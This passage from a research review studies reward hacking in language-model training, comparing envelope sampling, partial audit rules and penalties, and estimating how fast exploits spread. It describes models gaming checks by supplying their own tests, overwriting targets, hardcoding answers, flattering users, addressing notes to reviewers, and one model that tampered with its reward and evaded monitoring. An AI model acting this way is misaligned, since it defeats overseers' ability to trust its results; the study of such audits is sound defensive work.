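|---|---|---|---|
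| No training, for comparison | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Starting model | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

Labels on ordinary notes did little to remove the incentive to invent vital signs. Both sets of rewritten instructions discouraged invention, but the set based on ordinary notes only capped or reduced the score for vital signs. The set based on envelope notes gave the minimum score. The quality difference was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels mainly prevented harm, since quality barely rose above that of the untrained model.

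**Agreeing with the user.** In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. Each of the 58 questions had two possible answers, making 116 answers to label. Because there were only two, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the effect of training exactly without running it. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and training on the unrepaired judge raised this to 37.7%. The middle row of the next table shows the results when outputs are drawn from the copy trained on the judge, without the extra weighting.

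| Source of labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to label every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.4% | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Copy trained on the judge | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

The starting model needed about 31 times as many draws as the envelope, close to the factor of $1/\varepsilon\approx 32$ that the theory predicts.

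Most of the benefit came from sampling the copy, not from the weighting. In the clinical experiment, after 64 updates, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes when the labels came from the starting model, 4 with envelope labels and 1 with unweighted labels from the copy. The last two methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common. Sampling the copy works because training on a flawed judge makes the exploit common, and therefore easy to find, in a copy that nobody will use.

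The weighting matters when the judge overrates several bad outputs by different amounts, because the copy then concentrates on the most overrated one and rarely produces the others. In a simulation with four such outputs, labeling samples from the copy corrected only one of the errors and left most of the loss, while labeling 64 samples from the envelope removed nearly all of it. But the envelope also uses labels on harmless rare outputs, and it needed about four times as many labels when the number of possible outputs rose from 5 to 17. Rejection sampling can also become impractical. In the same simulations, it would have needed between 240,000 and 13 million draws for each output kept. In the clinical experiment, the trainers avoided this by tuning the limit $S$ to keep about 80% of the copy's notes, which also kept the envelope close to the copy.

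## Language-model training with partial audits

Envelope sampling corrects a judge before training begins and adds no labels afterwards. Li and colleagues instead audited a share of the agent's own responses at every training step. They held the audit budget fixed and varied which responses to audit and how to score a caught exploit. This makes their study the most direct test so far of whether partial audits can stop a language model from exploiting its tests.

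### Two environments with exploits already present

In their LeetCode environment, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B solves programming problems. The exploit is to supply its own test function, as described in the first section, and the true check is the problem's real test suite. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The usual exploit is to overwrite the target, and the true check compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

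Each training step used 256 responses, either 16 to each of 16 LeetCode problems or 8 to each of 32 Countdown-Code problems. Li and colleagues first trained both models without audits until about a quarter of the responses were exploits (24.2% and 25.4%). They then trained copies for 40 more steps under different audit rules. The audit budget covered 33% of the responses that passed the cheap check in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. Responses that failed the cheap check needed no audit, because they could not pass the true check either. To measure the outcome, they ran the true check on every response but kept the extra results out of training. They recorded the design, main measure and decision rule of each comparison before it began. "Late in training" below means the last ten of the 40 steps.

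### Few passes, large advantages

Suppose $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass the cheap check with reward $a$, and the others fail with reward $b$. The group's mean is $b+(a-b)k/K$, so each pass lies $(a-b)(K-k)/K$ above it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $a-b$ and leaves each pass with an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

If only one of 16 responses passes, it gets an advantage of +3.75, whereas if 12 pass, each gets +0.56. An uncaught exploit gets the same advantage as a genuine solution, so training reinforces exploits most on problems where the agent seldom passes.

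The obvious new reward for a caught exploit is the reward for a failure, which is 0.5 in LeetCode, where a pass scores 3.5. Before the audit, a group with four exploits and 12 failures has a mean reward of 1.25, with each exploit 2.25 above the mean and each failure 0.75 below it. If the auditors catch all four exploits and score them 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update.

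Li and colleagues instead use the symmetric penalty described earlier, which they call the *reflected penalty*:

$$2b-a = 2\times 0.5-3.5=-2.5.$$

The group's mean is now −0.25, with the exploits 2.25 below it and the failures 0.75 above. The spread hasn't changed, so every advantage keeps its size but changes sign, from +1.68 to −1.68 for each exploit and from −0.56 to +0.56 for each failure.

This penalty deliberately differs from the true reward, which scores an exploit no lower than an honest failure. The penalty's exact size matters little in a group with only two distinct rewards. A milder penalty of −0.25 also suppressed exploits in the one run that used it.

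The next table shows the results of applying the reflected penalty to groups of 16 in which every pass is an exploit. As before, advantage mass is the sum of the exploits' advantages divided by the group size.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each uncaught exploit | Fall in advantage mass if the whole group is audited | Fall per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | +1.68 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
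| 8 | +0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 12 | +0.56 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 15 | +0.25 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit helps most in a group with few passes. Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by their number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. For example, with four groups of 2, 4, 9 and 15 passes and a budget of 10 audits, this *low-pass-first* rule audits all of the first two groups. It audits all of the third with probability 4/9, so the expected number of audits is 10.

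This order provably minimises the expected advantage mass among rules that audit whole groups, choose groups only by their number of passes, and give every caught exploit the same reward, assuming that the fall in expected advantage mass per audit never rises with the number of passes. This assumption fails if exploits are concentrated heavily enough in groups where most responses pass. On saved batches from both environments, the rule was optimal within this class in 123 of 144 checks and very close to optimal in the rest.

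### The same budget, spent at random or on low-pass groups

Random audits with the same penalty and budget failed. The table gives the range over three LeetCode runs for each audit rule and the result of a single run for training without audits.

| Audit rule | Exploits late in training | Responses that supply their own tests | Audits in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 53.4% | 98.3% | 0 |
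| Random single responses | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% | about 2,650 on average |
| Random whole groups | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Low-pass groups first | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 1,314–1,385 |

With low-pass-first audits, exploits fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. The rule also needed about half as many audits, because the budget is a share of the passing responses and fewer responses pass once exploits are rare.

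The failure of random audits is consistent with the earlier calculation that, at this budget, an exploit still earns on average three times as much reward as a failure. The low-pass-first rule makes an audit certain or almost certain where the exploit would gain most. In the first five steps, 55–63% of its audits caught an exploit, compared with 44–46% of random group audits.

The difference carried over to held-out problems. The models trained with random group audits exploited the tests in 49–62% of responses, and those trained with low-pass-first audits did so in at most 0.3%. The share of correct solutions hardly differed, because many responses supplied their own tests and also solved the problem. On the easiest third of another set of held-out problems, the models trained with random group audits supplied their own tests in 98.6% of responses, but only 1.9% of responses were exploits.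 On the hardest third, they supplied their own tests in 94.0% of responses, and 31.8% were exploits. Trainers who count exploits only on easy problems could therefore miss that a model almost always supplies its own tests.

In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with 50.1% exploits, compared with 0.1% for the low-pass-first rule. The random-audit run was also 5.3 percentage points less accurate on held-out problems.

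### How small the budget can be

On LeetCode, the low-pass-first rule still worked when the audit budget fell to 20% of passing responses, with exploit rates of 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs. At 10% it failed, and the exploit rates were 40.2% and 45.0%, because corrections in the few audited groups no longer outweighed the reinforcement of exploits in the unaudited ones.

A 10% audit budget can be enough if each audit is given more weight. When Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, exploits fell to 0.04% with 456 audits, a third of the number used at the larger budget. The unbiased group-level correction left exploits at 0.8% with 540 audits. Each result comes from one run.

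Raising the penalty was less effective. Exploits were still rising at the end of the run with a penalty of −11.5, described earlier, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when Li and colleagues continued it with a fresh optimizer state. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a larger penalty, but not that of a factor applied after the division.

The 20% figure isn't a fixed threshold either. The main LeetCode runs started from a model with 80 steps of unaudited training. When Li and colleagues started from a model with 120 such steps, the exploit rate under the low-pass-first rule with a 20% budget was still 31.3% late in training.

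A heavy penalty also changes how trainers should spread random audits. With a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 40%, auditing single responses gave an average exploit share 29 points lower than auditing whole groups, in both pairs of runs. One very low reward raises its group's standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of any uncaught exploits in the same group, so it helps to spread the caught exploits over many groups. With a penalty of 0, auditing whole groups did slightly better on average.

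Li and colleagues calculated each audit rule's advantage mass at the start of a run and predicted that exploits would disappear if it was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. But a more negative value did not always mean fewer exploits. A rule that audited parts of groups had a lower advantage mass than low-pass-first, yet when training started from step 120, it ended with 47.8% exploits, compared with 31.3% for low-pass-first.

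### Scoring a caught exploit as a failure

Auditing the right groups helps only if the penalty for a caught exploit is strong enough. When a caught exploit scored the same as a failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left exploits at 46%, and auditing eight random groups left them at 42%. Audits that start with the fewest passes seldom reach groups with at least 12 passes, and those groups' share of all exploits rose from about half to over 80% as exploits spread.

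Exploits can persist even under a full audit. Li and colleagues audited every passing response in three runs and scored each exploit as a failure, which amounts to training on the true reward. Late in training, exploits still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of responses. With the reflected penalty and the same full audit, exploits disappeared in all three runs.

One reason is that groups whose passes are all exploits then contribute nothing. Another is that the true check covers only the solution, so a correct response that also includes its own tests keeps its full reward, which reinforces the habit of including them. In the worst of the three runs, 16% of responses were of this kind. An unbiased estimate of the true reward would have had both weaknesses, because they come from the reward itself.

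### The price of unbiased corrections

In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared low-pass-first audits with two unbiased methods that used the same audit budget: inverse-probability weighting of single responses, without division by the group's standard deviation, and the group-level correction. Both unbiased methods targeted the reflected penalty of −0.8, and both reduced exploits, to less than 1% with single-response audits and 0.4–2.2% with group audits.

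They cost accuracy, however. The next table gives the difference from low-pass-first audits on 1,000 held-out problems, in percentage points, for each random seed.

| Training method | Share of passes audited | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 100% | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |
| Weighted audits of single responses | 28% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Weighted audits of groups, uniform probability | 28% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
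| Weighted audits of groups, more often where few pass | 28% | −1.2 (one run) |

The full audit serves as a control because, on any fixed batch, the group-level correction has the same average update. The full audit stayed within about two points of low-pass-first, so the average update did not cause the correction's loss of accuracy. The loss must come from the randomness of the estimate and from how the method allocates its audits. Changing only the allocation recovered most of the loss, although choosing the probabilities required extra labels.

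Low-pass-first audits avoid most of this randomness in exchange for bias. At each step, the rule uses rank to decide whether to audit a group in nearly every case, and it never multiplies a correction by a large weight. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness is harmful.

Other explanations fit less well. The weighted methods sometimes produced answers that hit the length limit, but letting those answers continue to twice the limit hardly changed the gaps. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't explain the loss with single-response audits either, because low-pass-first did even better without that division, finishing 14.0 and 9.4 points ahead in the two seeds tested. In LeetCode, the group-level correction matched low-pass-first in accuracy, but this is weak evidence because accuracy there barely changed even when half of all responses were exploits.

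The projected correction of Moya and colleagues had worked on a half-billion-parameter model but did badly here. The original version wrecked the Countdown-Code model within one step. When Li and colleagues adapted it to the Adam optimizer, exploits rose to 64.8%, whereas they ended at 15.2% without the projection. These results come from single runs, and the original guarantee does not apply to the modified method. Still, the method leaves the proxy reward in place, so ordinary training keeps reinforcing the exploits that the correction is meant to counteract.

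### Where to audit

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman recommend the opposite allocation, targeting groups with more passes to reduce the variance of the estimated update. They worked with fixed records of coding agents and did no training.

A calculation suggests that the two aims conflict less than the two recommendations do. Suppose that the passes in a group are either all exploits, with probability $\rho_k$, or all genuine, and that caught exploits get the reflected penalty. The audit probability that minimises variance is then proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_k/k}$, by the square-root rule from the section on noise. The fall in advantage mass per audit is proportional to $\rho_k\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$.

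Trainers might have to choose between auditing groups of 16 responses with 3 passes and groups of 16 with 12. To minimise variance, they should audit the 12-pass groups more often only if those groups are over four times as likely to consist of exploits. To suppress exploits, they should audit the 12-pass groups first if that ratio exceeds $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$. So both aims favour low-pass groups unless exploits are strongly concentrated where most responses pass. The variance-reducing probabilities that Li and colleagues used did favour low-pass groups. The disagreement may therefore come more from where false passes occur in the two datasets than from whether the aim is to reduce variance or suppress exploits.

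The methods still differ in how they treat low-priority groups. An unbiased correction must give every group some chance of an audit. The low-pass-first rule gives many high-pass groups no chance, so an exploit confined to easy problems could go unaudited for a whole run, although training would reinforce it more slowly there. The method in the last row of the table above is a compromise, since it audited every group with a probability of at least 10%.

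The best allocation also depends on how many responses each label covers. An engineer's review covers one response, but a single reference answer to a math problem is enough to grade every response to it. When one label covers a whole group, the gain per group matters more than the gain per response. In the earlier table, the gain per group is largest when half the group passes.

### Reference answers for a fifth of the problems

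In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this case using reference answers for 20% of mathematics problems. For the rest, the proxy reward was agreement with the most common answer in the model's own group of answers. Training on this proxy alone improves the model at first and then makes it worse, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the model more likely to repeat it.

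Their method, CARE, measures the value of a label by how far it would change a group's advantages, $\lVert A^{\text{true}}-A^{\text{majority}}\rVert$. This value is unknown before obtaining the label, so CARE trains two small classifiers on signals such as answer agreement, response length and the model's internal activations. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates how much correcting a wrong majority answer would change the advantages. CARE keeps the majority answers it rates most likely to be right, requests labels where the expected change is largest, and discards the other problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

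| Source of rewards | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| CARE, 20% reference answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Random 20% reference answers, majority for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit while wrong majority answers remained on the others. Training on the labelled problems alone worked better than adding the unreliable ones. This supports the most cautious option, leaving out unaudited episodes, at least when the proxy reward is this poor. Li and colleagues tried the same measure of label value in Countdown-Code, using the true verdicts to rank the groups. This suppressed exploits with 648 labels, compared with 1,403 for low-pass-first, but the ranking requires the true verdicts that trainers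 are trying to avoid collecting.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, used a fixed set of labelled problems instead of choosing which to label during training. They tracked how the model's pass rate on each problem changed over time, treating the majority answer as correct when there was no label. They trained on an unlabelled problem only if its pass rate changed in a similar way to those of the labelled problems. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, the model scored 42.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4% when trained on the labelled problems alone. Combining the rewards from labelled and unlabelled problems without this selection gave 40.0% at best.

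With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the score was 45.6%, matching the 45.5% from 45,000 labelled problems. Most of the reduction in labels came from needing fewer problems, since 4,000 labelled problems alone reached 43.1%.

### Estimating the error rate of the cheap reward

Trainers can also spend their labels on measuring how often the cheap reward is wrong. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, set aside 20% of the data to estimate the rate $\rho^+$ at which a reward model accepts wrong answers and the rate $\rho^-$ at which it rejects right ones. They then replaced every cheap reward $c$ by

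$$\frac{c-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

If errors occur at random at these rates, the corrected reward equals the true reward on average. In training without division by the standard deviation, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two small models and two reward models. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

This method can't suppress an exploit. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the $\rho^+$ in the numerator, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, which is 1.7 for the reward model that produced the largest gain ($\rho^+=0.020$, $\rho^-=0.392$). This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but an exploit still scores as well as an honest answer. The researchers also estimated $\rho^+$ from correct answers they had altered, not from errors the agent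 had learned to make. A reward model that accepts 2% of the altered answers might accept a particular exploit every time.

Some of the measured gains may be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that correcting the rewards alone should change nothing when training divides by the standard deviation, because the division cancels any shift or rescaling. Yet one run with this correction scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without it. If the two methods are equivalent, single runs can differ by nearly four points by chance.

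Using a learned detector removes the need for true labels during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector against a model that searched for exploits, then used it to scale down the reward of every suspicious response. On a coding task, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of test-gaming was 56.9% with ordinary training and 18.4% with this method, compared with 3.8% before reinforcement learning. The detector is itself a proxy reward that can be wrong, so the method contains no audits in the sense used here.

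### Conditions the experiments did not cover

Li and colleagues trained models with three and four billion parameters for 40 steps, so it is unknown whether exploits return in longer runs or whether larger models respond the same way. Their true evaluation was an automatic check that needed few resources and that they treated as reliable. None of these rules would stop an exploit that the true evaluation can't detect.

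Ordinary auditor mistakes would do more harm under the low-pass-first rule than under random audits. A lone genuine solution in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.75, and the rule always sends it for audit early. If the auditor wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty changes its advantage to −3.75. With reviewers who accept only 68% of good changes, as in METR's study, the average advantage would fall to $(0.68-0.32)\times 3.75=+1.35$. The agent would still learn from its rare successes on hard problems, but about a third as fast.

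The starting point matters most for timing. A quarter of responses were already exploits, so every batch of 256 contained about 60, and the first audits were bound to catch some. An exploit found in one response per thousand would appear about once every four batches. No run began with exploits that rare, and none had an audit budget below 10%.

In the LeetCode environment, full auditing checked about 130 passing responses per step, so a 1% budget would cover roughly one. The low-pass-first rule would use that audit on a group with very few passes. A new exploit on a problem the agent can't otherwise solve would be the only pass in its group, so it would be among the first candidates, while the same exploit on a problem the agent usually solves would be among the last.

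## How exploits appear and spread in observed training runs

Exploits were already common when Li and colleagues began their audits, so we can learn little from their runs about how a rare exploit spreads. Better evidence comes from runs in which researchers trained a policy on a flawed proxy reward without audits and recorded the true reward separately.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of three to eight billion parameters, rewarding them for the test result and, to a small degree, for correct formatting. They recorded the true reward with the exact check described earlier. Only two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the tests. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

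Some of those six models behaved differently after seeing a few examples of cheating. The researchers fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were exploits. The exploit share was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but it rose sharply within about 100 steps and peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the exploits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data, its exploit share stayed near zero throughout, so a single check of the data prevented exploits that audits would otherwise have had to catch.

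A rough calculation suggests that a 95% chance of catching the exploit before it reached 5% of responses would have required about four audits per step, or 1.6% of the 256 responses in each step. This uses the earlier formula for growth against detection and assumes that the exploit's share rose from 0.1% to 50% in 100 steps, so its log-odds grew by about 0.07 per step. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the chance would have been about 17%.

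### Growth rates from a planted reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports both starting shares and times. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded the use of one word, which it never mentioned to the model. The word stands in for an exploit, and a text search can detect it in a response.

The last two columns of the table are rough calculations that assume steady growth and 128 responses per step, the batch size in the experiment. The audit rate listed gives a 95% chance of catching the word before it appears in 5% of responses.

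| Rewarded word | Share at the start | Steps to 50% | Growth in log-odds per step | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 47.7% at step 100 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 6% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 15% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | Already above 5% |

In runs where exploits were common at the start, they spread at broadly similar rates. The figures given earlier imply growth of 0.20 per round in Moya and colleagues' unaudited run and about 0.04 per step in Li and colleagues' unaudited LeetCode run.

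Real growth is less steady than the table assumes. In other experiments by Prime Intellect, the share of responses containing the rewarded word "silver" stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half within roughly 20 steps. If "Tuesday" took 80 steps to reach 1% and 20 more to reach 47.7%, the required audit rate would be 4.3% instead of 3%.

Prime Intellect concludes that no starting share is low enough to be safe, but the rarest word it tested was not very rare. The published percentages match counts out of 640, so the starting share for "Tuesday" may be based on a single response. If an exploit started at one in a million responses, a run of 100 steps with 640 responses each would probably never produce it.

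### How many exploits come before the spread

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, counted exploits directly, so an audit rate can be estimated without assuming a growth rate. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A rule-based checker, hidden from the agent, supplied the true reward by comparing the final answer with a reference. It agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses.

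The original model gave such empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. To make exploits common enough to study, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of 14 patterns, each making up between 0.3% and 4% of the data. They then trained for 300 steps of 256 responses and counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that started from these fine-tuned models, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems or the three runs without planted patterns.

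In all 12 runs, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest *exposure*, which is the agent's probability of producing the pattern multiplied by the judge's probability of accepting it. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, agents exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the other in only one.

Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it spread. Patterns with less exposure took longer to collect a similar number. If engineers audit each response with probability $p$, the chance that they miss all $n$ rewarded exploits is $(1-p)^n$, which gives the following rough estimates.

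| Audit rate | Chance of no catch before the spread, 234 exploits | 804 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 1.3% | 5% | 0.003% |

Auditing 1.3% of responses, or about three per step, would therefore probably have caught each exploit in time. This is fairly close to the estimate for Countdown-Code, but both estimates are for small models and batches of 256, and both assume that the auditor recognises the exploit immediately.

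Auditing would have to continue after engineers caught and blocked the first exploit. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and another pattern spread in all four. In some of the other runs, a second pattern overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often.

### Flaws that training did not exploit

A flawed reward can also stay in place for a whole run without making exploits more common. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, checks each program with about three tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on those tests for 400 steps, with five random seeds, and used a replacement set of about 105 tests per exercise to identify rewarded programs that were probably wrong. These made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The log-odds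 that a rewarded response was probably wrong grew by about 0.0002 per step, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Two other models of similar size and a second set of runs that lasted 800 steps also showed no growth, probably because the accepted programs contained many unrelated mistakes rather than one trick that worked on every exercise. In the largest recurring group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models had also made the same kinds of mistakes before training.

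Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the larger test set. Only 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Using the larger test set as the true reward would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent number of errors. In an audited run, it would also have penalised many acceptable programs.

In one of Deng and colleagues' LeetCode environments, a program earned full reward if it passed the examples printed in the prompt. At first, most of the wrong programs that passed were genuine attempts at the problem, and far fewer had the example answers written into the code. But programs with hardcoded answers eventually dominated training. An audit before training would mostly have found the genuine attempts, whose errors were harmless.

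Competition from honest solutions can also stop an exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. They planted flaws in the training reward, such as accepting every response that contained a chosen phrase. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was at first and how well responses containing it scored on the true reward.

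Two of the tested phrases, both slightly associated with wrong answers, led to opposite results in OLMo3-7B. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of responses at the start of training. The model learned to answer correctly without it and reached a true reward of 0.89, about as high as with a flawless reward. "Reason step by" started at 12.8%. The model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its true reward fell to 0.02. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit gains little over honest attempts once most of them succeed, so a rare exploit can fail to spread if the model learns to answer correctly first.

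The same mechanism fits the difference between hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' study. On hard problems, an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. By contrast, Prime Intellect's planted word spread even when the visible task was already solved, because the word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so a solution without it always earned less than one with it.

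### Two ways of adding the true reward

Egashira and colleagues also trained versions of these runs with some access to the true reward, so the same flaw can be compared with and without correction, which is rare. The most destructive flaw was accepting any response that contained the word "python". The models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and OLMo3-7B ended with 2% of its answers correct, compared with 93.5% under a flawless reward.

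In one variation, the reward accepted only some of the wrong responses that contained the word. If acceptance is drawn independently for each response, this is equivalent to auditing the remaining fraction at random and giving the audited responses their true reward, without weighting. At 80% acceptance, or a 20% audit rate, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50% acceptance, the models stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost as well as with a flawless reward.

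In another variation, the researchers used the true reward for every response in some steps and the flawed reward in the others. Using the true reward in one step out of ten mostly repaired the runs with milder flaws. In the "python" runs, this only slowed the collapse, but using the true reward in every second step stopped it. In most cases the agent kept the rewarded phrase but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. An exploit's visible sign can therefore remain common after the harm is gone, so engineers who count only that sign would misjudge the result.

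Neither variation used inverse-probability weights. The results support the earlier calculation that unweighted audits need a high rate, but they don't show whether weighted audits at 1% would have worked.

### What laboratories disclose about reviewing training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the fullest account among the disclosures considered here. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

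Anthropic's automated system reviews all training environments before and during runs. By the spring of 2026, staff were creating environments faster than they could check them, so the company froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after they were repaired. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

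These percentages refer to environments, not episodes. Anthropic does not say in this account what share of training episodes it reviews, or whether it ever weights the reward of a reviewed episode to represent unreviewed ones. It responded to the findings by making repairs and returning to an earlier model. The return also removed what the model had learned from the exploits, which repairs alone would not do.

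Other developers describe similar repairs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 environments that revealed some form of the reference answer to the agent, often in error messages or feedback. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks in one set (about a fifth), the finished solution was still in the project's files. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied fixes from a project's version history. Its developers removed the history and protected the test files from changes.

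A companion experiment by Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, indicates what such repairs may prevent. Researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The experiment doesn't measure how common exploits are in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws.

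### Unnoticed exploits and missing comparisons

Every growth rate above covers only exploits that the researchers knew to look for. Lyu and colleagues searched for 14 patterns, and Prime Intellect searched for a word it had chosen. An exploit that these searches missed would not appear in the figures, even if it spread through the whole run.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case that became visible only in released models. OpenAI had trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to favour responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned further models on those responses, which spread the behaviour. A reviewer looking for falsified tests would have had no reason to flag it. Anthropic had a more serious failure of this kind, and wrote in its assessment of several cybersecurity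 incidents that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe.

The true reward is often an approximation as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scores open-ended answers with a panel of three advanced models from different families. The score then depends less on the quirks of any one model, but an answer that all three overrate still counts as good.

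We also can't tell from an unaudited run how audits would have changed it. The estimates above give the chance of a first catch, but that catch would change the agent, which might then turn to another exploit, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one. Comparing one audited run with one unaudited run wouldn't isolate the effect of audits, because runs also differ by chance. Deng and colleagues trained a model ten times on each of eight training recipes. For each recipe, they used five runs to predict when exploits would typically reach half of responses in the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, even though the runs for each recipe differed only in their random draws.
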